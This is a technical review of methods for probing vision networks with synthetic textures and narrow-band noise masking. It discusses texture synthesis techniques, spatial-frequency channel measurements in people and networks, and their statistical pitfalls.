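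Equal spectra guarantee equal means and equal RMS contrast, but not equal histograms. Scrambling brings the distribution of pixel values closer to a bell curve. A texture of white dots on a dark ground therefore loses its bright extremes as well as its outlines, and a unit that responds to bright spots would respond differently to the two images even if it did not detect edges. Matching the scrambled copy's histogram to the original's changes the spectrum again, so matching both requires alternating between the two corrections and checking the remaining error. The scrambled copy can also have pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1 when the original does not, in which case both images need a lower contrast.

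To test one band, the experimenter can pass both images through the same filter, which keeps their spectra equal. But this removes the alignment between the band and its neighbours, which sharp outlines depend on. Alternatively, the experimenter can scramble only the phases inside the band. This leaves the power spectrum unchanged, and the network still receives the band in its context.

### Victor and Conte: correlations between neighbouring checks

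Victor and Conte (2012), in *Local image statistics*, build textures from black and white checks and control how often each of the 16 possible patterns appears in a 2 × 2 window. The patterns' probabilities have to be the same everywhere in the texture, which leaves ten free numbers, as *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* explains. One sets the balance of black and white, four describe pairs of checks, four describe triples, and one describes all four checks together. With white as +1 and black as −1, each number is the average product of the checks it describes.

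The power spectrum depends only on the balance and the pairs. An experimenter who sets those five numbers to zero can change a triple or the four-check number without altering the spectrum. For the four-check number, α, a short recipe is enough:

1. Colour the first row and the first column at random.
2. For each remaining check, multiply the values of its left, upper and upper-left neighbours.
3. Give the check that product with probability (1 + α)/2, and the opposite value otherwise.
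4. Enlarge every check to the chosen number of pixels.

At α = 1, every 2 × 2 window contains an even number of white checks, and the texture shows rectangular blocks with long contours. At α = −1, every window contains an odd number, and the texture is full of corners. At α = 0, the checks are random. Any two checks are independent at every value of α, so all these textures have the same expected spectrum. They also have the same two pixel values, so using random checks as the matched noise avoids the histogram problem.

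The spectra match only on average. In an even texture, each check is the product of a row sign and a column sign, so a frequency that happens to be weak in the row signs is weak along a whole line of the frequency plane. The power at a single grating varies between samples of even texture with an SD of about 1.7 times its mean, compared with 1.0 for random checks. Yu, Schmid and Victor (2015) used 1,024 samples of each type in *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2*.

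Check size determines which spatial frequencies contain most of the energy. On a 224-pixel grid, checks 4 pixels wide alternate at 28 cycles per image (cpi) at most, and most of their energy is below 56 cpi. Doubling the check size halves both figures.

Yu and colleagues also used two four-check templates of other shapes, called "wye" and "foot". People hardly notice these correlations, and few of the monkey neurons they recorded distinguished them from random checks. These textures are a useful control because a network that separates them from random checks relies on structure that people hardly notice. The odd textures need more care because they are even at twice the spacing, where the products of the smaller windows multiply to (−1)⁴ = 1.

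Different types of correlation can differ in visibility even at the same intensity. Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues (2021), in *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, found that rats were more sensitive to four-check than to three-check correlations, the same order as in people. They also published software that generates all the standard types. However, the black and white squares in these textures don't resemble anything in a photograph, so a network may respond weakly only because the images are too far from its training data.

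### Portilla and Simoncelli: joint statistics of wavelets

Portilla and Simoncelli's method of 2000 starts from a photograph of a texture. It uses wavelets, which are small filters that each respond to one frequency band and orientation at one place. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* describes the procedure, which runs as follows for a grey image:

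1. Filter the photograph at several scales and orientations, commonly four of each.
2. Record each filter's linear output, whose sign depends on phase, and its magnitude, which measures local strength regardless of phase.
3. Multiply outputs from neighbouring positions, orientations and scales, and average each product over the image. Add simple pixel statistics such as the mean, variance and skewness. This gives about 1,000 numbers.
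4. Start from noise and adjust it repeatedly until its numbers match those of the photograph.

The products of magnitudes capture edges, because filters at several scales respond strongly at an edge. In a random-phase texture, the components in separate bands are independent, so a strong response at one scale does not predict a strong response at the next.

The method preserves the power spectrum only approximately. It measures correlations over short distances, typically within a neighbourhood of 11 pixels at each scale. These correlations determine a smoothed version of the spectrum, so a sharp peak from a strictly regular pattern may come out broader. The scrambled copy of the synthetic texture avoids this problem because it has the same spectrum as the synthetic texture itself.

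Okada and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*, interpret these statistics in terms of frequency. They kept a texture's ordinary spectrum and a second spectrum, which describes how the energy in each band varies across the image, and randomized the phases. The result looked similar to the original, so variation in local contrast may account for much of the difference between a natural texture and matched noise. *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* found that people detect this structure mainly in fine detail. Low-pass filtering a texture and its matched noise can therefore remove most of the visible difference between them.

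### Gatys and colleagues: Gram matrices of network features

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-chosen filters with the layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. A layer with N filters turns an image into N feature maps with M positions each. If F_ik is the activation of filter i at position k, the layer's Gram matrix is

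G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

The sum over positions discards where features occur and keeps which features occur together. To make a new texture, the algorithm starts from white noise, computes the Gram matrices Ĝ of the noise, and measures the mismatch

L_CNN = Σ_l w_l E_l, with E_l = Σ_ij (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² / (4N²M²),

where l runs over the chosen layers and w_l is the weight of each. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, gives the gradient of L_CNN with respect to every pixel. An optimiser then changes the pixels to lower the mismatch while the network's weights stay fixed, and repeats this hundreds of times.

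The choice of layers determines how much structure is kept. Gatys and colleagues obtained images close to spectrum-matched noise when they used only the lowest layer. This is expected because the first filters are 3 × 3 pixels, and products of their outputs mostly reflect correlations between pixels at most two steps apart. When they used all layers up to the fourth pooling stage, the results were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures. Adding layers one at a time therefore produces a graded series from noise to full structure, but the spectrum can change and needs to be checked at each step.

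The full version matches about 852,000 numbers. Using one layer per scale gives nearly the same quality with about 177,000, still more than the number of pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The method also treats the image's borders differently from its interior, because VGG-19 pads the image with zeros and some filters respond only along the borders. It is safer to synthesise a larger image and keep only the middle.

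### Adding the power spectrum as a constraint

The basic method fails on regular patterns such as brick walls. It reproduces single bricks but loses their even spacing, because a Gram matrix compares features at the same position and contains little information about how distant parts of the image relate. *Texture Synthesis Through Convolutional Neural Networks and Spectrum Constraints* (Liu and Gousseau, 2016) reports trying larger filters and more layers without success. Regular spacing produces strong peaks in the power spectrum, so the paper adds the difference in spectrum to the mismatch that synthesis minimizes.

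At each step, they find the image with the photograph's spectrum that lies closest to the current image x̂. For grey images, this is x̂ with its own phases and the photograph's amplitudes:

x̃ = F⁻¹( |F(x)| · F(x̂)/|F(x̂)| ).

Here F is the Fourier transform and x is the photograph. The new mismatch is L = L_CNN + (β/2)‖x̂ − x̃‖². The extra term adds β(x̂ − x̃) to the gradient, which pulls every pixel towards x̃. Liu and Gousseau used β = 10⁵ with layer weights of 10⁹, values that depend on how the software scales images and activations. For colour images, they applied the phase change of the grey version to all three channels to keep the channels aligned.

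The constraint restored the layout of checkerboards, brick walls and decorative tiles with practically no extra computation, though it failed on one pattern with a very complex layout. *High resolution neural texture synthesis with long range constraints* (2020) uses the same constraint in a coarse-to-fine scheme, where each stage starts from the enlarged result of the previous one.

Because the spectrum constraint is one of several terms, the final spectrum is close to the photograph's but not identical. Replacing x̂ with x̃ once more at the end makes the two spectra identical, and the scrambled photograph can then serve as the matched noise.

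### The test on human observers

Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017), in *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*, tested whether people can tell such textures from photographs. The full study, which Funke (2023) reprints in *Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, used 12 grey texture photographs of 256 × 256 pixels and ten synthetic versions of each photograph per method. On every trial, observers saw three different patches, two from the photograph and one from a synthetic version or the reverse, and picked the odd one out. Guessing gave 33% correct. The patches appeared either for 200 milliseconds to the side of where observers fixated or for two seconds while observers moved their eyes freely.

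In the brief presentation, observers could not distinguish the Portilla-Simoncelli version from the photograph for 11 of the 12 textures, and the Gatys version for 10. With free inspection, the numbers were 4 and 9. The second experiment added the spectrum constraint and had five observers, two of them authors. The constraint made two more textures, a metal floor and roof tiles, hard to tell from the originals, although one author still identified the metal with high accuracy. No method reproduced a photograph of glossy sweets.

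Liu and Gousseau report that their constraint does not worsen results where the basic method already works. However, observers were slightly better at spotting the constrained versions of beans, bricks, flowers and grass, which raises some doubt about this claim. With so few observers, the difference may be due to chance.

A method that copied the photograph and shifted it sideways would also have passed the test. Wallis and colleagues checked for copying by searching each photograph for the best match to pieces of its synthetic versions. The matches were no closer than those between two pieces of the same photograph.

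Human judgement is still a weak check on textures used to test networks. Wallis and colleagues noticed that the coarse structure was mostly in place after 200 rounds of optimisation and that later rounds mainly removed high-frequency noise. Some of that noise can remain in the final texture, and a network may detect it even if people miss it. An experimenter should compare the final spectrum with the target up to 112 cpi before interpreting any response to fine detail.

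### When the stimuli come from a network

The Gatys method is circular when it uses one network's features to make stimuli for testing others. Suppose an experimenter compares VGG-19 with a vision transformer by measuring how much each network's responses differ between structured textures and matched noise. The structured textures contain the correlations that VGG-19's layers measure, but may lack others that only the transformer uses. VGG-19 could then show a larger difference even if both networks depend equally on structure in photographs.

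The method can also work with untrained features. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, matched the Gram matrix of a single layer of random filters, from 3 to 55 pixels wide, and often produced textures as good as those from VGG-19. Gatys and colleagues had reported that random weights fail, but Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect that the optimiser stopped too early in those tests. Random filters remove the bias towards one trained network, but the samples vary less. In some deeper random networks, the procedure reproduced the original image exactly, which is a serious problem when a measurement needs many independent samples.

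Using a more brain-like network to generate the textures does not seem to help either. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared many convolutional networks and found no correlation between how well they modelled the visual system on standard measures and how human-like their Gram matrices were.

It is hard to say how much the circularity matters in practice. De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, applied all three synthesis methods to the same 5,640 photographs and compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers. For every kind of synthetic texture, the transformers' representations were similar to one another and different from VGG-19's. This gap was smaller for the original photographs. Circularity alone can't explain the gap, because it also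 appeared for the Victor-Conte and Portilla-Simoncelli textures, which are made without VGG-19. The transformers also predicted the odd-one-out choices of 51 people better than VGG-19 did, so VGG-19 gained no decisive advantage from supplying the features for some of the stimuli. The study cannot show whether close relatives of VGG-19 benefit, because it included only one convolutional network.

### GramStatTexNet: statistics with names

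*GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines the wavelet filters of Portilla and Simoncelli with the Gram matrix of Gatys and colleagues. Its filters turn a colour image into 240 filtered images, and the method matches the correlation of every pair, including each image with itself. This gives 240 × 241/2 = 28,920 correlations. Nine pixel statistics bring the total to 28,929 statistics, none of which come from a trained network.

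The statistics are grouped into named families by what their two filters share. The cross-scale family, for example, has 540 correlations between filters that differ only in scale, and the cross-orientation family has 324 between filters that differ only in orientation. The largest family has 15,336 correlations between filters that differ in phase type and also in scale, colour or orientation.

DuTell and colleagues compared the methods on photographs from 47 texture categories, using nine automatic measures of similarity to the original. GramStatTexNet beat a colour version of Portilla-Simoncelli with 8,400 statistics in 30 to 46 of the categories, depending on the measure. It also beat the Gatys method, which uses about 30 times as many statistics, in 32 to 46 categories on the six measures that use no deep network. The Gatys method did better on the other three measures, which do use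 deep networks. One of these, LPIPS, compares images using the same VGG features that the Gatys method optimises, so its result is clearly circular. The random-filter method of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues scored slightly higher than GramStatTexNet but used 18 times as many statistics.

These scores are less informative about textures than they seem, because several of the measures, such as SSIM, compare images position by position, although a good new sample of a texture should have its elements in different places. DuTell and colleagues ran no test with human observers, so the claim that their textures match those of Gatys and colleagues in quality remains open.

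One way to test whether a network uses one of the named families is to leave it out of the synthesis and see whether the network's response changes. In the paper's ablations, the families closest to the classical Portilla-Simoncelli set preserved only the coarse character of a texture when matched alone. Yet leaving out the largest family caused little visible loss, because the remaining statistics largely determine the missing ones. Anyone who drops a family should therefore confirm that its statistics changed in the finished image. Otherwise, an unchanged response is no evidence that the network ignores the family.

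### Choosing a stimulus

| Question | Stimulus | Compare it with | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is energy in a band enough to drive the response? | Random-phase texture | The same contrast in another band | No response may mean that the network needs edges |
| Does the band matter only when it contains structure? | Structured texture, filtered to the band | Its phase-scrambled copy, filtered in the same way | Histograms differ |
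| Which local correlation matters? | Victor-Conte texture with one triple or four-check correlation | Random checks of the same size | Spectra match only on average, and the images look unnatural |
| Does natural-looking structure matter, without features from a trained network? | Portilla-Simoncelli or GramStatTexNet | Phase-scrambled copy | The first misses some structure, and nobody has tested the second on people |
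| How does a network respond to realistic surfaces? | Gatys texture | Phase-scrambled copy | Possible bias towards networks like VGG-19 |
| Does regular spacing matter? | Gatys texture with the spectrum constraint | The same texture without the constraint | The two spectra differ, so peaks in the spectrum may explain the result |

A comparison of several networks needs at least two synthesis methods that use different features. If the ranking of the networks changes with the method, the result depends on the stimuli as much as on the networks.

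## Masking photographs with narrow-band noise and comparing networks with people

Critical band masking adds noise to one frequency band at a time and measures how much of it an observer can tolerate. The method comes from research on hearing. *The auditory filterbank* (Patterson, 1995) recounts an experiment that Harvey Fletcher described in 1940, in which he hid a pure tone in noise centred on the tone and varied the width of the noise band. Only the noise close to the tone's frequency made the tone harder to hear. *Fletcher and the power spectrum model of hearing* (Carlyon, 1995) describes the model that grew out of this result, in which the ear has filters and a tone's threshold depends on how much noise energy passes through the filter centred on it. Noise outside the filter doesn't affect the threshold, so an experimenter can map the filter by moving the noise to different frequencies.

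Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, extended the method from tones to letters. Letters are a harder case because their energy covers many frequencies. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, point out that every band contains enough information to tell letters apart, yet people in masking experiments use only a narrow one. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, cite Solomon and Pelli for a bandwidth of about two octaves and put the band's centre at one to three cycles per letter.

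The channel's centre frequency depends on the size of the letter. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* reports that, across several fonts and alphabets at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees, the channel's frequency grew only as the 2/3 power of the letter's line frequency, the number of strokes crossed per degree. Majaj, Pelli, Kurshan and Palomares reported the same rule in 2002. Doubling a letter's size halves its line frequency, so the channel's frequency falls to 2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63 of its previous value in cycles per degree, but rises by a factor of 1.26 in cycles per letter.

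One can't work out the channel from the stimulus alone. Young and Smithson (2014), in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel*, blurred letters with three kinds of optical aberration and found that the change in the letters' spectrum did not predict how the channel shifted.

### The protocol for photographs

In 2023, Subramanian and colleagues adapted the method so that people and networks could do the same task. It runs as follows:

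1. Choose photographs from 16 everyday ImageNet categories, such as bear, chair, knife and truck. People can't memorise the full 1,000 classes. The experiment used a fixed set of 1,100 photographs.
2. Resize and crop each photograph as usual, turn it grey and reduce its contrast to 20% of the original.
3. Make Gaussian noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cpi, with an SD of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16. With the noise-free condition, this gives 4 × 7 + 1 = 29 conditions.
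4. Add the noise to the photograph and ask for the category. For a network with 1,000 outputs, average the probabilities of the fine classes that belong to each of the 16 categories and take the category with the highest average.
5. In each band, find the noise SD at which accuracy falls to 50%.
6. Fit a bell curve to the seven thresholds. This curve is the channel.

Fourteen people each did 50 practice trials with feedback and 1,050 test trials without it, clicking one of 16 buttons with no time limit. The 76 networks were all pretrained and included convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and networks with adversarial training.

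Each combination of noise strength and frequency band had only about 31 images. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is therefore about 9 percentage points, so a single network's thresholds are imprecise. The human thresholds are more precise because they pool the answers of 14 people.

### Checking the noise

With mid-grey at 0.5, a contrast of 20% keeps pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6. The darkest pixel is then 0.4 above black, or 0.4/0.16 = 2.5 SDs of the strongest noise. Clipping would affect about 0.6% of the noise values at such a pixel and about 0.2% at a mid-grey pixel, which is 3.1 SDs from both black and white.

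The choice of grey matters a little. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with brain scans, scaled the contrast about a grey of 0.449, the average of the three usual ImageNet means. The pixels then lie between 0.36 and 0.56, and the darkest are only 2.2 SDs from being clipped.

In the 2023 supplement, Subramanian and colleagues found clipping in just two images, with 20 clipped pixels, at the highest noise strength and frequency. This is surprisingly few, because Gaussian noise with an SD of 0.16 should clip about 90 of the 50,176 pixels even in a uniform mid-grey image. The final noise may therefore have been weaker than labelled.

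The position of the bands is also uncertain. The top band is centred at 112 cpi in one part of the paper and 128 cpi in another, and in the supplement it runs from 112 to 224 cpi. A 224-pixel grid can't represent most of that range. The noise came from a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into successively coarser layers, and neighbouring layers overlap in frequency. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore report the measured SD and spectrum of each band instead of the nominal values.

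### From thresholds to a channel

Before fitting the curve, Subramanian and colleagues converted each threshold to a score. A band scores 4 if noise of 0.02 is enough to bring accuracy down to 50%, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even 0.16 is too weak. They numbered the bands from k = 0 (1.75 cpi) to k = 6 (112 cpi) and fitted

score(k) = A · exp(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²).

Three properties of the channel follow from the fit:

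- bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.355σ octaves
- centre = 1.75 × 2^μ cpi
- peak sensitivity = 2^(A − 4), which equals 1 when noise of 0.02 is enough.

In this fit, σ is the width of the curve, not the strength of the noise. For the averaged human data, A = 4.00, μ = 4.50 and σ = 0.42. The centre is 1.75 × 2^4.5 = 39.6 cpi, halfway in octaves between the bands at 28 and 56 cpi. The bandwidth is 2.355 × 0.42 = 0.99 octaves; the paper reports 1.00, calculated from the unrounded σ.

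The width of the fitted curve is poorly determined. At k = 4 and k = 5, the curve has a height of 4 × exp(−0.5² / (2 × 0.42²)) ≈ 2, and it is practically zero in every other band. So people must have reached 50% at an SD of 0.08 in the two bands around 28 and 56 cpi, and in no other band at any strength. That leaves only two non-zero points to determine three free parameters. With a peak of 4, both points are at half height, and because the bands are one octave apart, the width is 1.00 octave. A curve with a peak of 3 also passes through both points and misses the neighbouring bands by less than a tenth of a score step, but it is 1.31 octaves wide. With a peak of 5, the width would be 0.87 octaves.

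The fitted peak is hard to believe. It implies that noise of 0.02 centred on 39.6 cpi would stop people from recognising the photographs, but each of the two overlapping bands on either side required four times as much noise.

### What the networks' channels looked like

In the main paper, the networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, compared with 1.00 octave for people. Subramanian and colleagues describe them as two to four times as wide as the human channel, although the widest is nearly six times as wide. Noise at coarse and fine scales that hardly affects people therefore harms the networks' performance. Every kind of network the researchers tested had wide channels.

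The two extremes are less certain than the overall pattern. In the main paper, the narrowest channel belongs to a vision transformer, ViT-B, and the widest to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with ε = 1. But according to the σ values in the supplement, ViT-B's channel is 3.51 octaves wide, and the narrowest, at 2.28 octaves, belongs to an EfficientNet trained on noisy images. The widest channel in the supplement, at 8.85 octaves, belongs to SqueezeNet. Both SqueezeNet and that ResNet-50 are on the supplement's list of 12 networks too weak to be tested.

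Because there are so few noise strengths, different networks often get identical scores. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, for example, have the same fitted parameters. Two ResNet-50s with ordinary training, one of which is the ε = 0 baseline of the adversarial series, differ by about half an octave (3.98 and 4.45), so a difference of that size between two networks should not be interpreted.

Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and people, with the narrowest channel and a shape bias of 0.99, fit the same trend. Channel width alone explained 29% of the variance in shape bias across the 76 networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. Three unrelated predictors would explain only about 4%, so the relation is unlikely to be due to chance. It may come from differences between families of networks, since vision transformers and very large convolutional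 networks had most of the high shape-bias scores.

The result for adversarial robustness is weaker. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three properties explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under attack. But there were at most ten such networks, and the supplement has fits for only six. Three random predictors explain 33% of the variance on average with ten networks and 60% with six. The more robust networks had wider channels, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

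The attack was also unusually strong, able to change each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 25/255. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis with the more common limit of 4/255, the correlation between width and robustness disappeared among the adversarially trained networks. They attribute this to a ceiling effect, because even lightly trained networks could resist the weaker attack. Among the networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels tended to be more accurate under that attack.

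They also conclude that adversarial training widens the channel. The evidence for this is stronger than a correlation across unrelated networks, because the ResNet-50s in the series differ only in how strong the attacks were during training.

### How wide the human channel is

The comparison depends on the human width of 1.00 octave, which Subramanian and colleagues obtained by averaging everyone's accuracy and then fitting one curve. When they fitted each person separately and averaged the widths, they got 1.43 ± 0.54 octaves, while the centre hardly changed (39.1 cpi). They considered the two results similar and used the first. If they had used 1.43 octaves, the widths for the main paper's networks would be 1.6 to 4.2 times the human width instead of 2.3 to 6.0 times.

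Averaging people's data made the curve narrower, although it should make the curve broader if their channels peak at slightly different frequencies. The coarse scoring described above probably caused the narrowing.

Later work from the same group supports the higher value. In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues refitted the data of the same 14 people and obtained about 1.5 octaves. Their new model doesn't reduce the data to seven thresholds. It predicts every single answer, in three steps:

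- S(f) = exp(−(log₂ f − log₂ f₀)² / 2w²) is the observer's sensitivity to noise at frequency f.
- D = SD × S(f) is the effective strength of the noise, which then passes through a saturating function, E = (1 + κ)D / (D + κ).
- The probability of a correct answer falls as E rises, along a logistic curve.

The channel's width is now the range of spatial frequencies over which people tolerate at most twice as much noise power as at the centre. This width is 2w√(ln 2) ≈ 1.67w, so a width of 1.5 octaves means w = 0.90.

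The old and new widths measure different things. At the edges of the old 1.00-octave channel, the tolerated SD was four times its value at the centre, which is 16 times the power. The new 1.5-octave width is measured where the tolerated power only doubles. In the new model, the logarithm of the tolerated power grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so a factor of 16, or four doublings, is reached at twice the distance of one doubling. Measured at the old edges, the refitted human channel would be 3.0 octaves wide, not far from the 3.98 octaves of ResNet-50. This doesn't prove that the gap is small, because the network's width could also change under the new model. But the 1.5 octaves for people can't be compared with the four octaves that Subramanian and colleagues still quote for networks until both are fitted the same way.

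The new fit also lowers the centre from 39.6 cpi to between 14 and 19 cpi, a drop of roughly an octave or more. The human centre of 39.6 cpi should therefore not be used as a precise target for networks.

In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) showed seven people noisy photographs 3, 6 and 12 degrees wide for 200 milliseconds. The channel was about 1.5 octaves wide, in agreement with the earlier measurement, and its centre followed the same 2/3 power rule as for letters. If the rule holds exactly, going from 3 to 12 degrees raises the centre by a factor of 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 in cycles per image. The 2023 observers viewed the images from different distances, so there is some uncertainty about the centre of their channel.

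The channel also depends on what the photograph contains. In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024) removed the background behind the objects, and the median channel width rose from 1 to about 1.5 octaves. They suggest that people use frequency to separate an object from its background, and can use more frequencies when there is no background. This makes it harder to accept the 2023 paper's view that the one-octave channel is a fixed property of human vision. Even for letters, that paper cites a width of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves from Majaj and colleagues.

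The method adds noise to photographs instead of presenting noise alone because a system can evidently respond to noise in a band without that noise disturbing recognition. In brain scans of ten people, the range of noise frequencies that activated the visual cortex widened from 2 octaves in V1, the first visual area, to 5 octaves in areas that respond to objects. The range in which noise made the photograph harder to decode from brain activity stayed at about 2 octaves throughout. *Revealing spatial-frequency channels in an ensemble encoding model of human fMRI*, an earlier simulation by Ozcelik, Subramanian and colleagues using a model of brain scans, also found a constant width, of one octave.

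### When the 50% threshold fails

A threshold of 50% correct assumes that the network scores clearly above 50% without noise. Many networks do not, because grey photographs at a fifth of their normal contrast are unlike anything in their training. If a network starts at 48%, its accuracy is below 50% in every condition. Every band then scores 4, and the fit returns an infinitely wide channel, even if noise has no effect on the network. Subramanian and colleagues excluded 12 of 88 networks for this reason, including the ResNet-50s with the strongest adversarial training.

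A network that starts just above the 50% threshold will seem to have a wider channel than a more accurate network, even if both depend on the same frequencies. A network that starts at 55% crosses the threshold after losing 5 points, while one that starts at 90% has to lose 40, so the first will seem sensitive to noise in many more bands.

The remedy is to divide each accuracy by the network's own accuracy on noise-free, low-contrast photographs and set the threshold where this ratio falls to 50%. A network that starts at 40% accuracy then has its threshold at 20% accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues proposed this in their supplement, tried it on some of their networks, and found similar channels. They did not adopt it because each network would then have a different standard.

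Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used the normalised threshold as their main method. They tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, using all 1,000 ImageNet classes and all 50,000 validation photographs in every condition. This many photographs reduces the standard error at 50% correct from 9 percentage points to 0.2. Normalising was essential because low-contrast photographs are much harder to assign to one of 1,000 classes than to one of 16. For an ordinary ResNet-50, it reduced the measured channel width from 11,295 octaves to 5.67 and moved the channel's centre from 3,682 cpi to 54.7 cpi.

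The normalised test can show whether adversarial training really widens the channel or merely makes networks worse at low contrast. Both studies tested a series of ResNet-50s trained against attacks of increasing size ε, measured here as the root of the summed squared pixel changes:

| ε in training | Width from the 2023 fits, absolute threshold (octaves) | Width in Gavrikov and Keuper, normalised threshold (octaves) |
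|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.45 | 5.67 |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 5.67 |
| 0.03 | 3.91 | 5.67 |
| 0.05 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| 0.1 | 4.87 | 6.45 |
| 0.25 | 6.41 | 7.86 |
| 0.5 | No fit listed | 7.86 |
| 1 | On the exclusion list | 7.86 |
| 3 | On the exclusion list | 7.47 |
| 5 | On the exclusion list | 7.92 |

The channel widens under both thresholds, so weakness at low contrast can't fully explain the widening. Most of it occurs by ε = 0.25, and stronger training adds little. But the seven bands cover only seven octaves, so a width of 7.86 means only that noise harmed the network in nearly every band. The widest normalised channel, 10.46 octaves, comes from a network trained with a different limit on the attack.

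Gavrikov and Keuper kept the four noise strengths and the scoring, and many of their networks again share identical fits. Their peak sensitivities cluster at 1, the value for the weakest noise in the test, which they take as a sign that the measure isn't working properly. They also found no correlation between widths measured with 16 classes and with 1,000. A width is therefore comparable only with others from the same version of the test. (They used their widths mainly to see whether the channel predicts generalisation, a question for a later section.)

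Normalising accuracy with 16 classes requires a small correction for guessing. Chance is 1/16 = 6.25%, so a network that starts at 40% accuracy has lost half of its above-chance accuracy at (40 + 6.25)/2 ≈ 23%, not at 20%. The correction is negligible with 1,000 classes.

### Why tolerant networks seem to have narrow channels

Normalising doesn't cure another fault in the scoring, which is that the score stops at zero for any threshold above 0.16. Suppose a network has these thresholds in the seven bands, from coarse to fine:

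above 0.16, 0.16, 0.08, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, above 0.16.

The scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we join them with straight lines, the curve drops to half its maximum 1.5 octaves on either side of the peak, so the channel is 3 octaves wide. If a better version of the network tolerates exactly twice as much noise in every band, the scores become 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, and the width falls to 2 octaves. The channel is a third narrower even though the network's relative sensitivity to the bands hasn't changed.

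A width taken at a fixed ratio, such as twice the noise power tolerated at the centre, does not have this fault. But it requires thresholds in the bands around the peak, and a very tolerant network may not reach them at an SD of 0.16. Stronger noise would clip in an image file, but a network accepts numbers below 0 and above 1, so an experimenter who compares only networks can add the noise directly to the input array. If people take part too, the experimenter can instead halve the contrast of the photographs, which has nearly the same effect as doubling the noise, though more networks will then fail even without noise.

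For a new measurement, it is best to:

- show the same photographs in every condition, at least several hundred of them
- use finer steps of noise strength, for example factors of √2 instead of 2
- fit the individual answers, as in the 2026 model, and fit people and networks in the same way
- report the noise-free accuracy and the SD tolerated at the peak next to the width.

It makes sense to speak of a channel only if a filter adds up the noise power that passes through it, as the method assumes. According to the 2026 paper, Solomon and Pelli tested this in people by combining two noises from separate bands, and the effects nearly added up. The same test can be run on a network. Suppose two bands have thresholds of 0.04 and 0.08. Adding noise at 71% of the threshold in both bands at once (0.028 and 0.057) supplies half of the tolerable power from each, so accuracy should fall to the same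 criterion. If it falls much further or much less, the curve describes the network's response to one band at a time and can't predict the effect of broader noise.

### Foundation models

All the networks in the original experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and most had learned from ImageNet alone. Foundation models learn from much larger collections, often of images paired with text, and people then use them for many tasks. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, ran the 2023 protocol on more than 1,200 models, including CLIP and its open reimplementation, OpenCLIP. These are some of their widths:

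| Model | Training | Width (octaves) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Image–text pairs | 2.76 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Two billion image–text pairs | 2.89 |
| The same | Then ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 3.75 |
| The same | Then 12,000 classes, then 1,000 | 2.50 |
| BEiT ViT-L/16 | Filling in hidden parts of images | 2.56 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16 | The same, with targets derived from CLIP | 2.11 |
| The same | Also ImageNet-22K, with about 22,000 classes | 0.83 |

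The original CLIP and OpenCLIP models therefore have channels at the narrow end of the 2023 range, but well above the human value of 1.00. Further training on ordinary ImageNet widened OpenCLIP's channel by almost an octave, so a result for a foundation model does not carry over to a fine-tuned version. Models trained with more classes had narrower channels. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues attribute this partly to the more detailed labels, although these models were also trained on more images.

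Larger models also tended to have narrower channels. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues extend this trend to predict a one-octave channel at about 31 billion parameters. The prediction is weak, because the BEiT-V2 model with a width of 0.83 octaves has only about 300 million. That width is also smaller than the spacing of the noise bands, so the test can't distinguish it from 1.00. They describe one version of BEiT-V2 as matching the human curve perfectly, but agreement on two or three coarse scores is only a modest match.

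General tolerance to noise could explain much of the trend. The conference abstract *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma* (Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reports that many recent models recognise objects in band-limited noise better than people do. This scoring gives such models narrower channels even if their relative sensitivity to the bands stays the same, as the example above showed. Separating the two explanations would require refitting the 1,200 models with a width measured at a fixed ratio.

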